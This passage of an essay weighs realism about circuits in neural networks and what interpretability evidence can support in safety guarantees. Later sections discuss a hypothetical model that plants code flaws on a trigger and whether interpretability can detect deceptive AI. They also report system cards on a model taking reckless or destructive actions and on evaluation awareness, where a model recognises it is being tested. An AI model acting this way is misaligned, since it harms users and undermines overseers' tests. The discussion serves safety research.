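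The units that the architecture privileges may still be the wrong ones for describing what a network has learned, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example from earlier work, in which a network learned to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance because the objects match in both pairs. Researchers could not match groups of neurons to the steps of the obvious algorithm until they rotated the space of a layer's activations. A realist therefore needs an argument that the *learned* units are unique.

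### The no-miracles argument

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt a famous argument for scientific realism by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Scientific theories successfully predict new observations, and Putnam argued that this would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this reasoning twice, once about the network and once about the researcher's account of it:

1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
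2. This would be a miracle if their internal representations and computations did not correspond, at least roughly, to anything in the world that produced the data.
3. So a successful network probably contains an approximately true explanation, its ur-explanation.
4. Suppose a researcher's account predicts the activations at every layer, and the activations pass Harding's tests for representing something.
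5. It would be a great coincidence if such accounts regularly succeeded without matching the ur-explanation.
6. So the researcher's account probably matches it, at least approximately.

They add that the ur-explanation is unique, but none of the premises mentions uniqueness.

The part about the network is plausible, although it doesn't guarantee a tidy explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or on bags of faulty rules of thumb. The part about the researcher's account depends on how surprising its success would be if it were wrong. Let E be the claim that the account matches the ur-explanation, and D its success in predicting activations. By Bayes' rule,

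P(E | D) / P(not E | D) = [P(E) / P(not E)] × [P(D | E) / P(D | not E)]

The argument is strong only if P(D | not E) is small, and researchers can check this by applying the same method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports such a check on BERT, an older language model. Simple classifiers using the activations at any layer could identify positive film reviews much better than chance. But classifiers also did well on 100 randomised versions of BERT, and the trained model's advantage was not statistically significant at any layer. For identifying parts of speech, however, classifiers did better on the trained model's middle layers than on the randomised ones.

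Predicting one property of a text is much easier than predicting all the activations, so these results don't refute the argument. But they suggest that a method's success is evidence for an account only if the same method fails, or does clearly worse, on a network that has learned nothing.

### From structure to one structure

Bayes' rule also shows why the argument cannot establish that only one decomposition is correct. If two rival accounts, E₁ and E₂, both predict the activations perfectly, then P(D | E₁) / P(D | E₂) = 1, and the evidence doesn't change the odds between them. Classical mechanics, for example, can be formulated in terms of forces or in terms of energy, and the success of one formulation doesn't make the other's success a miracle.

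Geiger and colleagues describe two small circuits that make the problem concrete. Both take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and decide whether the two pairs show the same relation. The *stepwise* circuit computes B₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂, which is 1 if the second pair matches. It then outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. The *direct* circuit computes D₁, which is also 1 if the first pair matches, but its other part, D₂, works out the final answer from all four inputs at once, and the output copies D₂. One can translate between the two:

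D₁ = B₁

D₂ = 1 if B₁ = B₂, and 0 otherwise

B₂ = 1 if D₁ = D₂, and 0 otherwise

Someone who only records activations can describe either circuit in either vocabulary, and both descriptions will predict every activation correctly. Accurate layer-by-layer predictions therefore cannot show which vocabulary is right.

A realist can still point to a difference between the circuits. Overwriting B₁ in the stepwise circuit changes the answer, but overwriting D₁ in the direct circuit changes nothing, because no other part uses D₁ as an input. To imitate a change to B₁ in the direct circuit, a researcher has to set D₁ and also replace the rule that computes D₂. Simple interventions therefore reveal that the two circuits have different causal structures. But an intervention is simple only relative to a list of parts, which the circuit diagram provides here. In a trained network whose learned units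 appear only after a rotation, the realist can't assume such a list, because it is what they are trying to establish.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* compares such cases to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and researchers can tell them apart only by using a magnet. The paper argues from this example that what researchers can identify depends on the interactions available to them. A realist can reply that one filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet. This is right, but it only helps if the rival accounts predict different results for some interaction, perhaps one that nobody has tried yet.

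### Real patterns and short descriptions

Compression is one way to choose between accounts that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say a system has structure if describing how it generates its behaviour takes fewer bits than recording the behaviour. A pendulum's equation and starting position, for instance, replace an endless list of positions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that a pattern is real if it allows such a shorter description, whether or not anyone has noticed it. A realist could therefore say that the correct decomposition of a network is the one that gives the shortest description of what the network does.

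Dennett did not think that this singles out one pattern. Two observers can find different patterns in the same data if one accepts more exceptions in return for a simpler rule. Suppose the data are 10,000 binary digits, and it takes 14 bits to say where an exception occurs. Then

- a rule of 100 bits with 100 exceptions costs 100 + 100 × 14 = 1,500 bits, and
- a rule of 800 bits with 50 exceptions costs 800 + 50 × 14 = 1,500 bits.

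Both are far shorter than the data, so both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, and neither is shorter than the other.

Researchers face the same choice when a network almost follows an algorithm. If the network that compares pairs gets one kind of pair wrong, they can say that it follows the simple algorithm and sometimes errs, or that it follows a more complicated one and makes no mistakes. Geiger and colleagues point out that people who say the network *misrepresents* those pairs have chosen the simple algorithm, even though it fits the network less well.

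Symmetry can also prevent simplicity from deciding. In the two-pathway example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the smallest faithful circuits are {P} and {Q}. Swapping the pathways leaves the system exactly as it was, but turns one circuit into the other. If s is any measure of simplicity that depends only on the system, then

s({P}) = s({Q})

so no such measure can prefer one of them. Simplicity also ranks both above {P, Q}, the circuit that interventions single out. As the paper shows, if some explanation answers every question correctly, then adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect explanations.

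Exact duplicates are presumably rare in trained networks, so a small difference would usually break the tie. That is little help to a realist, because Q still carries the signal even if P takes one bit less to describe.

### Features that split and combine

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding learned units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units cannot be divided into smaller ones). Users choose how many features a sparse autoencoder learns. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features for one layer of GPT-2 small, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

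Researchers inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some made the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions more accurate, so its list of features was incomplete. Others made them less accurate because they duplicated information it already represented. Some of these duplicates resembled several of the smaller autoencoder's features at once, as if they were combinations. To check this, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the features themselves. It divided a feature for Einstein, for example, into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. The pieces were similar to features from smaller autoencoders, so a longer list of features was more complete but less atomic.

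Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A short list has six features, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them are active for a blue square. A longer list has nine, one for each combination, and only one is active at a time. The autoencoder's training penalises active features, so it favours the list of nine.

Description length instead favours the six units for individual colours and shapes over the nine for combinations. If all combinations are equally common, naming one of the nine takes log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, and naming a colour and a shape separately takes the same number, 2 × log₂ 3. The list of six is shorter, so the total description is shorter. Both measures are ways of making "simple" precise, but they give different units for the same activations.

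Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of list length is subjective, and recommend trying several lengths to see which suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results count more against this method than against realism, because a realist can attribute them to the penalty, which was not used to train the network. The realist could also test the colour example by changing the colour signal and checking whether later components still process the shape as before. If they do, the realist has a reason to prefer six features that does not depend on the length of the list.

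### Decomposing weights and training sparse networks

Other methods start from the weights, which contain everything the network has learned. Researchers at Apollo Research introduced one of them, parameter decomposition, in 2025. It writes the weights W as a sum of components,

W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

and searches for components that are simple and of which the network needs only a few for any one input. In toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the method recovered them. Requiring the components to add up to the real weights ties the decomposition to the network more closely than an autoencoder's approximate reconstructions do. But endlessly many sums have the same total, so it is still the preference for few and simple components that selects one, and a realist has to defend that preference.

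One can also build a network with clear boundaries between its parts. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were smaller and easier to understand than those in ordinary transformers, but greater sparsity made the models less capable. This result supports a modest realism, on which networks really do differ in how cleanly they divide into parts, but it doesn't show that ordinary networks divide in the same way.

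### Convergence across networks

If networks trained separately arrive at the same structure, that structure is less likely to be something researchers have read into them. Simon and colleagues count the recurrence of representations across models as one sign that a theory of deep learning is possible. They compare it to physics, where very different materials can behave alike near a phase transition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect convergence to their no-miracles argument. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which holds that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow and predict better. The no-miracles argument would explain this, because better predictors would all be approaching the true structure of the data.

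Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports realism about units less than it seems to. Researchers often compare representations by checking whether two networks place the same inputs close together. Rotating a network's activations leaves the distances between inputs unchanged, so two networks can match perfectly on this measure without sharing any preferred set of directions. A match shows that the representations have the same overall shape, but it doesn't show where to divide them. Simon and colleagues likewise expect their theory to describe mostly coarse, aggregate properties.

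Networks can also represent similar things but use them differently. Using their own measure, for instance, Sun and Toneva found little similarity between the ways GPT-2 and Pythia models identify the indirect object. Convergence is therefore better evidence that networks contain real structure than that this structure has only one correct division into parts.

### An algorithm for every network

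Putnam also gave the classic argument for doubting that a system has one correct description. In 1988 he argued that, on a naive view of what it takes to implement a computation, every ordinary object implements every computation of a certain simple kind. For example, a rock warming in the sun might pass through the states r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If "on" means "r₁ or r₃" and "off" means "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through on, off, on, off, so on this view it implements a switch that alternates between the two. According to Geiger and colleagues, John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

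The usual reply is that this mapping fits only what the rock actually did, while a real implementation must also match what *would* have happened if something had been changed. David Chalmers also required different parts of the system to correspond to different parts of the computation. Causal abstraction meets both demands because it compares how a network and an algorithm respond to matching interventions on their parts, so the rock objection should not apply to it.

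It isn't safe if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allow researchers to re-describe each layer's activations with any reversible function before matching them to an algorithm. They prove that a perfect match then exists between a network and any algorithm for its task, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
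- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that would lead to it.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because, if every input produces different activations, a complicated enough mapping can recover the input from them. The mapping can then calculate the value of every step in the algorithm, so in effect it carries out the algorithm itself. When a researcher overwrites one of these values, the mapping's inverse can select activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires.

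The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, so it doesn't imply that a network for adding also multiplies. But it doesn't constrain how the network gets those outputs, which is what a circuit is supposed to explain. Geiger and colleagues call it an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings in practice, including for networks that violate the last assumption. They tested Pythia models on the indirect object identification task, with an algorithm that determines which of two orders the names come in and uses that order to select the answer. With a powerful nonlinear mapping, models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were still random. After full training, the match was worse in the two smallest models, which never learn the task. In the largest model,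 with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to master the task only after about 3,000 steps.

Powerful mappings sometimes failed. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the task with two pairs and tested an algorithm that first copies one of the inputs and then computes the answer from it. The score stayed at about 50%, which is chance for a yes-or-no answer. They suspect that their nonlinear mapping was not powerful enough. The theorem guarantees only that a mapping exists, so a search for one can still fail.

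### Is restricting the mappings principled?

Realists can respond by disallowing mappings that perform the computation themselves. It is unclear whether they have a reason for this other than saving their position.

Geiger and colleagues think that even a contrived mapping gives a minimal kind of implementation, because a researcher can use it to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation explains much. People usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do in untested cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces. If the child follows the stepwise algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should be able to compare arrows too. This prediction works only if the child processes arrows through the same steps, and a mapping that merely fits the tested cases gives no reason to expect that.

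Whether a mapping generalises to new inputs doesn't depend on anyone's choice, so it gives a realist an objective test. Sutter and colleagues found that a mapping learned on sentences with one set of names scored poorly on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which researchers used only linear mappings, which include rotations, and could predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the new versions gave the price in a different currency.

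The case for linear mappings is less complete. One advantage is that later layers can easily read information stored linearly. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, scores from linear mappings also rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, as expected if these mappings detect what the model has learned. The researchers found this suggestive but could not turn it into a formal argument, and linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Geiger and colleagues report that small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store it in a clearly nonlinear way. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. Linearity is therefore an empirical hypothesis about certain networks, and a realist who assumes it for all networks will sometimes miss real structure.

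A more general rule would count the mapping as part of the explanation:

total length = length of the algorithm + length of the mapping + length of the exceptions

Under this rule, a mapping that carries out the algorithm itself has no advantage, because its own length counts against it. Sutter and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters needed a complicated mapping when its weights were random, but simpler mappings reached a perfect match as training went on. Training changed the network in a way that made the algorithm a better description of it. However, the rule doesn't set a limit on the extra length, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a mapping's complexity against its accuracy.

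Restricting the mappings is thus principled, and it removes the threat that every algorithm describes every network equally well, but more than one good description may remain. Méloux and colleagues matched two different algorithms perfectly to the same small network by grouping its neurons, without re-describing the activations first. Geiger and colleagues also expect the right restrictions to vary with the kind of system and the task, and they tie claims about implementation to what people want to explain. A conditional realist can include some of this in the definition of the phenomenon, for instance by asking how the model completes sentences whatever names they contain. The explainer still has to say which new cases matter, and two decompositions may predict all of them equally well.

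## Safety guarantees: what each view allows them to claim

A researcher who only wants to understand a network can use whichever of two equally good decompositions is more convenient. The choice matters more to someone who wants to show that the network is safe, because a part that one circuit leaves out may still cause harm.

A guarantee is a claim that a system will stay within a stated limit on every input in a stated set, or will exceed it at no more than a stated rate. It needs better support than the absence of failures so far. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and railways long before AI developers did. A guarantee can be one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside tests, past experience and expert judgement.

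Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees may fail unexpectedly if they rest on an incomplete understanding of a model. How much an incomplete circuit matters depends on the claim. Suppose developers suspect that a language model adds security flaws to code whenever the prompt mentions a certain company. After searching the model for the circuit responsible, they might claim that

- the model contains a circuit that produces the flaws,
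- the model contains no such circuit,
- removing the circuit removes the behaviour, or
- a check that raises an alarm when the circuit is active will also work on new inputs.

### A harmful circuit is present

This claim is the easiest of the four to support because one example is enough. Conditional realists have to specify the behaviour, for instance which flaws and prompts count, and say what makes a part relevant. The claim is then true if the parts they found contribute to the flaws in ordinary runs. Strong perspectivalists also have to state the settings of the search. They claim that these parts produce the flaws under those settings, and anyone can check this by repeating the search.

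On either view, it hardly matters whether the circuit is unique. If another team finds a different circuit for the same flaws, the model still contains a circuit that produces them.

A claim that a circuit is present can be false even when interventions have the effect it predicts. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had proposed that such networks sort the reorderings into classes called cosets, and had tested this explanation with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, and the results still appeared to support it. Developers who think they have found a harmful circuit should therefore run the same experiments on a model that they know lacks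 one.

### No harmful circuit is present

To support this claim, developers have to rule out every circuit that could produce the flaws, and a search that finds nothing doesn't rule them out. GPT-2 small is very good at indirect object identification (IOI), yet more than half of Mahale's specifications yielded no circuit for it. An analyst who used one of those specifications to look for a harmful behaviour could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

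Conditional realists have to add that the search would have found the circuit if there were one. Realism doesn't support that claim. A suitcase either contains a bomb or doesn't, but a clear scan doesn't show that it's safe if the scanner can't penetrate the lining. Similarly, there may be a fact about whether some parts of the model form a harmful circuit, but developers can't rely on it if their criteria fail to identify the circuit's boundary.

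Strong perspectivalists have to add that no circuit is found under any reasonable settings, and say which settings are reasonable. Otherwise a developer could report finding no circuit after choosing settings that rarely detect anything.

A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model contains a harmful circuit, and d the probability that the search finds such a circuit if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

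P(harmful circuit | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If there is a 10% chance that a model contains a circuit for a harmful behaviour, and a search has a 90% chance of finding such a circuit when it exists, then finding nothing lowers the probability that the model contains one to 1.1%. If the search has only a 50% chance of finding it, the probability falls to 5.3%. Developers can estimate this detection rate by planting harmful behaviours in copies of a model and counting how many investigators find, although a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one acquired in ordinary training. Redundancy is a further problem, because a search that stops at the first circuit will miss any others that produce the same behaviour.

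### Removing the circuit removes the behaviour

If either of two pathways can produce the flaws, deleting one leaves the other able to produce them. Researchers have found circuits in real models that do the same task but share few or no parts, so developers can't assume the circuit they found is the only one.

Developers would have to remove what Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a blocking set, which is a set of parts whose removal leaves no working circuit. In the earlier system with parts A, B1 and B2, the working circuits are {A, B1}, {A, B2} and the whole system. Removing A leaves no working circuit, and neither does removing both B1 and B2. Removing only B1 leaves {A, B2}, even though B1 belongs to a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares a part with every working circuit,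 provided that adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. Language models can violate this condition, since some heads lower the score of the right answer.

The definition makes removal claims precise, but they are still hard to prove. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, which can form 2¹⁵⁶ (about 9 × 10⁴⁶) subsets. Even in small vision models, Hadad and colleagues tested only potential blocking sets with at most three parts.

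Removal is a problem for conditional realism because correctly identifying a mechanism's boundary may not be enough to eliminate the flaws. If the mechanism consists of the parts that produce the flaws in an undamaged run, it leaves out true spares, so developers could remove all of it and still see the flaws return when the spares take over. The realist has to specify a broader phenomenon, the model's ability to produce flaws even after developers have edited it, and find a boundary for that.

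Strong perspectivalists have to say which kind of ablation counts as removal. This choice is less arbitrary in practice than it sounds, because developers have to choose some way of editing the model before they release it. People can then test the edited model without agreeing on where the circuit ended, but the tests cover only the inputs testers try.

Even if the security flaws disappear, the developers may not have removed a specific mechanism. Ablating a circuit can also worsen performance on other tasks, as it did in Li and Subramani's experiments. The model may just have become worse at writing code, so the developers should also check what else has changed.

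### A check on the circuit will work on new inputs

A check needn't cover the whole circuit. In the system with parts A, B1 and B2, every correct output depends on A, so an alarm attached to A would detect them all. An alarm attached to B1 would miss any run in which B1 failed and B2 took its place. The developers need a part that is active in every harmful case, and they can find one without knowing exactly where the circuit ends.

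Anyone making a safety guarantee needs to know whether the part will also be active in cases they haven't seen. Conditional realists also have to claim that the same mechanism produces the flaws on the new inputs. They can define the phenomenon to cover all programming languages, for example, but if they have studied only Python, their evidence may not show where the boundary lies for the other languages. Strong perspectivalists can treat the check as a tool and judge it by its predictions, but they also have to say which new inputs matter and show that the check works on them.

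Statistics can provide a limited guarantee that doesn't mention a boundary at all. Suppose the check catches 300 out of 300 harmful test cases. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

so the developers can be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. This assumes that they drew the test cases at random from the same range of cases that will occur in use. That assumption can easily fail, and even a small change, like the new names in Sutter and colleagues' test sentences, can make a tool much less accurate.

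### When the choice of circuit does not matter

A circuit can also support a guarantee through a limit on its error. Let N(x) be a score for how strongly the network favours a harmful output on input x, and C(x) the score that the circuit gives on its own. Suppose that for every x in a set X,

|N(x) − C(x)| ≤ e

If safety requires the score to stay below L, and the circuit stays at least m below it throughout X, then

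N(x) ≤ C(x) + e ≤ L − m + e

So if the margin m is larger than the error e, the network is within the limit on every input in X.

For example, let L be 5. One circuit never scores above 4.2 on X and is always within 0.5 of the network, so the network's score is at most 4.7. Another circuit shares no edges with the first, never scores above 4.3 and is always within 0.3 of the network, so the network's score is at most 4.6. Both bounds are correct, and nobody has to decide which circuit is the real one. A third circuit might reach 4.8 with an error of up to 0.6. It would show only that the network's score is at most 5.4, which is too weak to be useful but doesn't suggest that the network is unsafe.

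If the safety limit applies to the difference between two logits and each logit can be off by e, the difference can be off by 2e, so the margin has to be larger than 2e. The usual faithfulness scores don't provide a value for e because they are averages, and the gap on a single input could be much larger. The guarantee also covers only inputs in X. On an input outside X, the circuit could score 4 and the network 9.

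Hadad and colleagues show that researchers can establish such limits for small networks that classify images. They run a network and a circuit side by side on the same input and use a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. The region consists of all images that differ from certain given images by no more than a small amount. For comparison, they also found circuits in the ordinary way, by testing sample images, and checked how many of those stayed within the allowed error throughout the region:

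| Images | Ordinary circuits within the limit | Average size (ordinary / certified) | Average search time in seconds (ordinary / certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 parts | 0.23 / 2,971 |
| Handwritten digits | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 parts | 0.31 / 612 |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 parts | 0.11 / 991 |
| Runway views from an aircraft | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 parts | 0.01 / 180 |

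All certified circuits stayed within the limit and were only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. They took longer to produce, and current verifiers can't handle the largest models.

The same method can remove one arbitrary choice from a circuit search, which is what values to give the activations outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues certified some circuits for every combination of values that those activations can take over the region, rather than just setting them to zeros or averages. Circuits they found using zeros or averages passed this test only 33–63% of the time. An analyst who uses the stricter test doesn't have to justify a particular replacement, but still has to choose the region.

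A network can have more than one certified circuit for the same behavior. Hadad and colleagues construct an example in which a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. One of its parts computes x₂ directly, so that part alone is a perfect circuit. Two other parts compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and XORing their outputs also gives x₂. The two circuits share no parts, and both have zero error on every possible input.

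The combined network contains the original, so a verifier that can handle the combination can usually check the original's safety directly. In that case, the circuit makes the network easier to understand but adds little to the safety guarantee unless it also makes the proof easier.

### Proofs that rely on an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to make proofs easier in this way. They trained 151 tiny transformers, with one attention head each and no MLP blocks, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

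Running such a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but the number of sequences grows too quickly for this to work on larger problems. Gross and colleagues therefore used their explanation to shorten the proof. They showed that the model is right about a sequence if it is right about certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. Checking only those took about four million times fewer operations and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Their even shorter proofs also relied on the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. One of these took another 16 times fewer operations but proved an accuracy of only 70.2%.

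In these proofs, the researchers replace any activity the explanation leaves out with the values that would reduce accuracy the most, which they call pessimal ablation. If the explanation leaves out something important, the bound on accuracy is therefore low but still valid.

Different explanations can support different bounds without contradicting each other. If a model is right at least 95.3% of the time, it is also right at least 70.2% of the time. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, and there is no need to pick one as the correct kind. Realists and perspectivalists both have to accept the bounds, but a realist might regard the explanation with the tighter bound as closer to the actual mechanism, while a perspectivalist might say only that it is more useful for this purpose.

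Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used such proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine reorderings. Their program builds a simplified network from an explanation and checks by what margin it scores the right answer above every wrong one. If this margin is larger than the possible difference between the simplified network and the real one, the real network must be right too. The explanation based on cosets gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks they trained. With their own explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to test every input. In many of the networks where this proof failed, they found that the weights did not match their explanation.

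*Evaluating Explanations* presents such proofs as a way to assess any causal-mechanistic explanation, since the bound reflects its accuracy and the length of the proof reflects its simplicity. But a low bound is weak evidence against an explanation because, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues point out, the proof may make the bound lower than it needs to be.

### How far the proofs have scaled

Researchers had to write each of these proofs by hand for one kind of model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general method that can, in principle, turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it was trained on. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features.

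The difficulty is that errors can grow from layer to layer. If e_ℓ is the largest possible error after layer ℓ, then

e_ℓ ≤ K_ℓ · e_{ℓ−1} + t_ℓ

where K_ℓ is the most by which the layer can magnify an existing error, and t_ℓ is the new error that the explanation introduces at that layer. Suppose that each layer can at most double the error and adds 0.1. The bound on the error is then 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 409.5 after twelve. The actual error may stay small, because errors in different directions often cancel, but the proof can't assume that they do unless someone explains why. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with one attention head. When they simplified each of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one.

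The experiments in *Interactions between crosscoder features* mostly used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were vacuous for the whole model, meaning that they ruled nothing out, but informative for a single MLP layer. One source of error is that several features often affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total input that a neuron received from features. Penalising this overlap when training the crosscoder raised the share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. This makes the features easier to analyse one at a time, but it was not enough to give a useful bound for the whole model.

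Another approach is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights without running it on examples. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also funded the work by Gross and colleagues, studies ways to do this. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), its method beat random sampling for wide networks with random weights. Such methods could be especially useful for rare failures, which a random sample is likely to miss. But unlike a proved bound, an estimate can be wrong in either direction, and the 2026 result concerns networks that haven't been trained. Neither approach provides a guarantee for current language models.

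### Can interpretability reliably detect deception?

Leading researchers disagreed in 2025 about how much to expect from interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the field should aim for something like a brain scan for AI models, which would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. The essay describes an early success in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

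Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda argued that current tools make errors and leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and that researchers rarely have a known right answer to check them against. Showing that a model is *not* deceptive is particularly hard, because the tools may have missed something. Nanda didn't expect other methods to be highly reliable either, and recommended interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

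The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. A tool that detects 90% of problems would meet Amodei's goal of detecting most of them. As calculated above, a negative result from such a tool would lower a 10% suspicion to about 1%. This would be valuable, but it is not a guarantee for a model with millions of users. Nanda objects mainly to claims of near-certainty, and his objection applies most strongly to claims that a harmful circuit is absent. The dispute depends little on whether circuits have real boundaries, since a tool can miss a circuit on either view.

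### What developers reported in 2026

Developers publish much of their safety evidence in system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes these as technical reports on how companies develop, evaluate and deploy AI systems.

Anthropic's system cards show that interpretability is now part of routine safety testing, mostly to support claims that something is present in a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Analyses of its activations indicated that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic also monitored activations for signs that the model knew it was being evaluated or graded but didn't mention it. These claims concern what a model represents, so they don't require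 anyone to say where a circuit ends.

In another system card, Anthropic says it experimented with three interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles (language models that answer questions about other models' activations), and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs come closest to circuit discovery because they trace how features influence one another and the output.

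Anthropic has also suppressed a model's internal representations of being tested and then repeated its behavioural audits to find out how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the test. This method has the same difficulty as claims about removal, because the model may represent the same information in more than one way. If the behaviour stays the same, either the awareness made no difference or the researchers suppressed only part of it.

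Investigators can also measure what a model represents without learning how that affects its behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that the evidence connects the awareness to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse outside the tests.

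One of Anthropic's risk reports is closer to a safety case. It divides its argument into numbered claims, one of which is that the model can't undermine the alignment assessment. Exploratory interpretability work supports this claim, as do several other kinds of evidence, such as tests of the model's capacity for sabotage. The report also says that the model has no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. A search can't easily support a claim of absence, so the argument sensibly doesn't rest on interpretability alone.

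Evidence from outside interpretability can also change a risk judgement. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The company said it changed the rating because it became more uncertain after disclosures of incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

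### What European law requires

System cards like these are largely a developer's own choice of what to report, but the European Union's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems, such as those that banks use to assess loan applicants. Mahale quotes the relevant duties from the consolidated text of July 2026, which includes the changes made by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744:

- Annex IV, point 2(b), requires the provider's technical documentation to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms".
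- Annex IV, point 2(e), requires an assessment of the technical measures that people need in order to interpret the system's outputs.
- Article 86(1) gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

None of these provisions mentions circuits. A provider that includes one anyway should be cautious, because the IOI circuits in Mahale's study failed even a lenient test of stability. A conditional realist who presents a circuit as the system's logic would have to specify the behaviour and show that other competent analysts find the same boundary. A strong perspectivalist who does so would have to list the settings used and disclose that other reasonable settings give different circuits. A provider could avoid having to do either by filing an error bound and the inputs for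 which it holds, but so far this is possible only for small networks.

Article 86 concerns the people affected by a system. Someone refused a loan wants to know which facts about the application mattered, not which attention heads processed them. Mahale therefore wrote two kinds of statement for each circuit, one for the people who oversee the system and one for the people it affects. The statements for affected people begin with the part of the input that mattered most. A conditional realist can accept this difference because the two audiences are asking about different phenomena.

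Some explanations for applicants don't depend on a circuit. The bank can find out whether a higher income would have changed the decision by rerunning the system with a higher figure, and the answer is the same whichever circuit an analyst prefers. A statement that the applicant's nationality played no part is harder to support, because the bank has to rule out every way it could have affected the decision. Changing the nationality on the form tests whether the system uses that entry directly, but the system could still infer nationality from the applicant's name or postcode.
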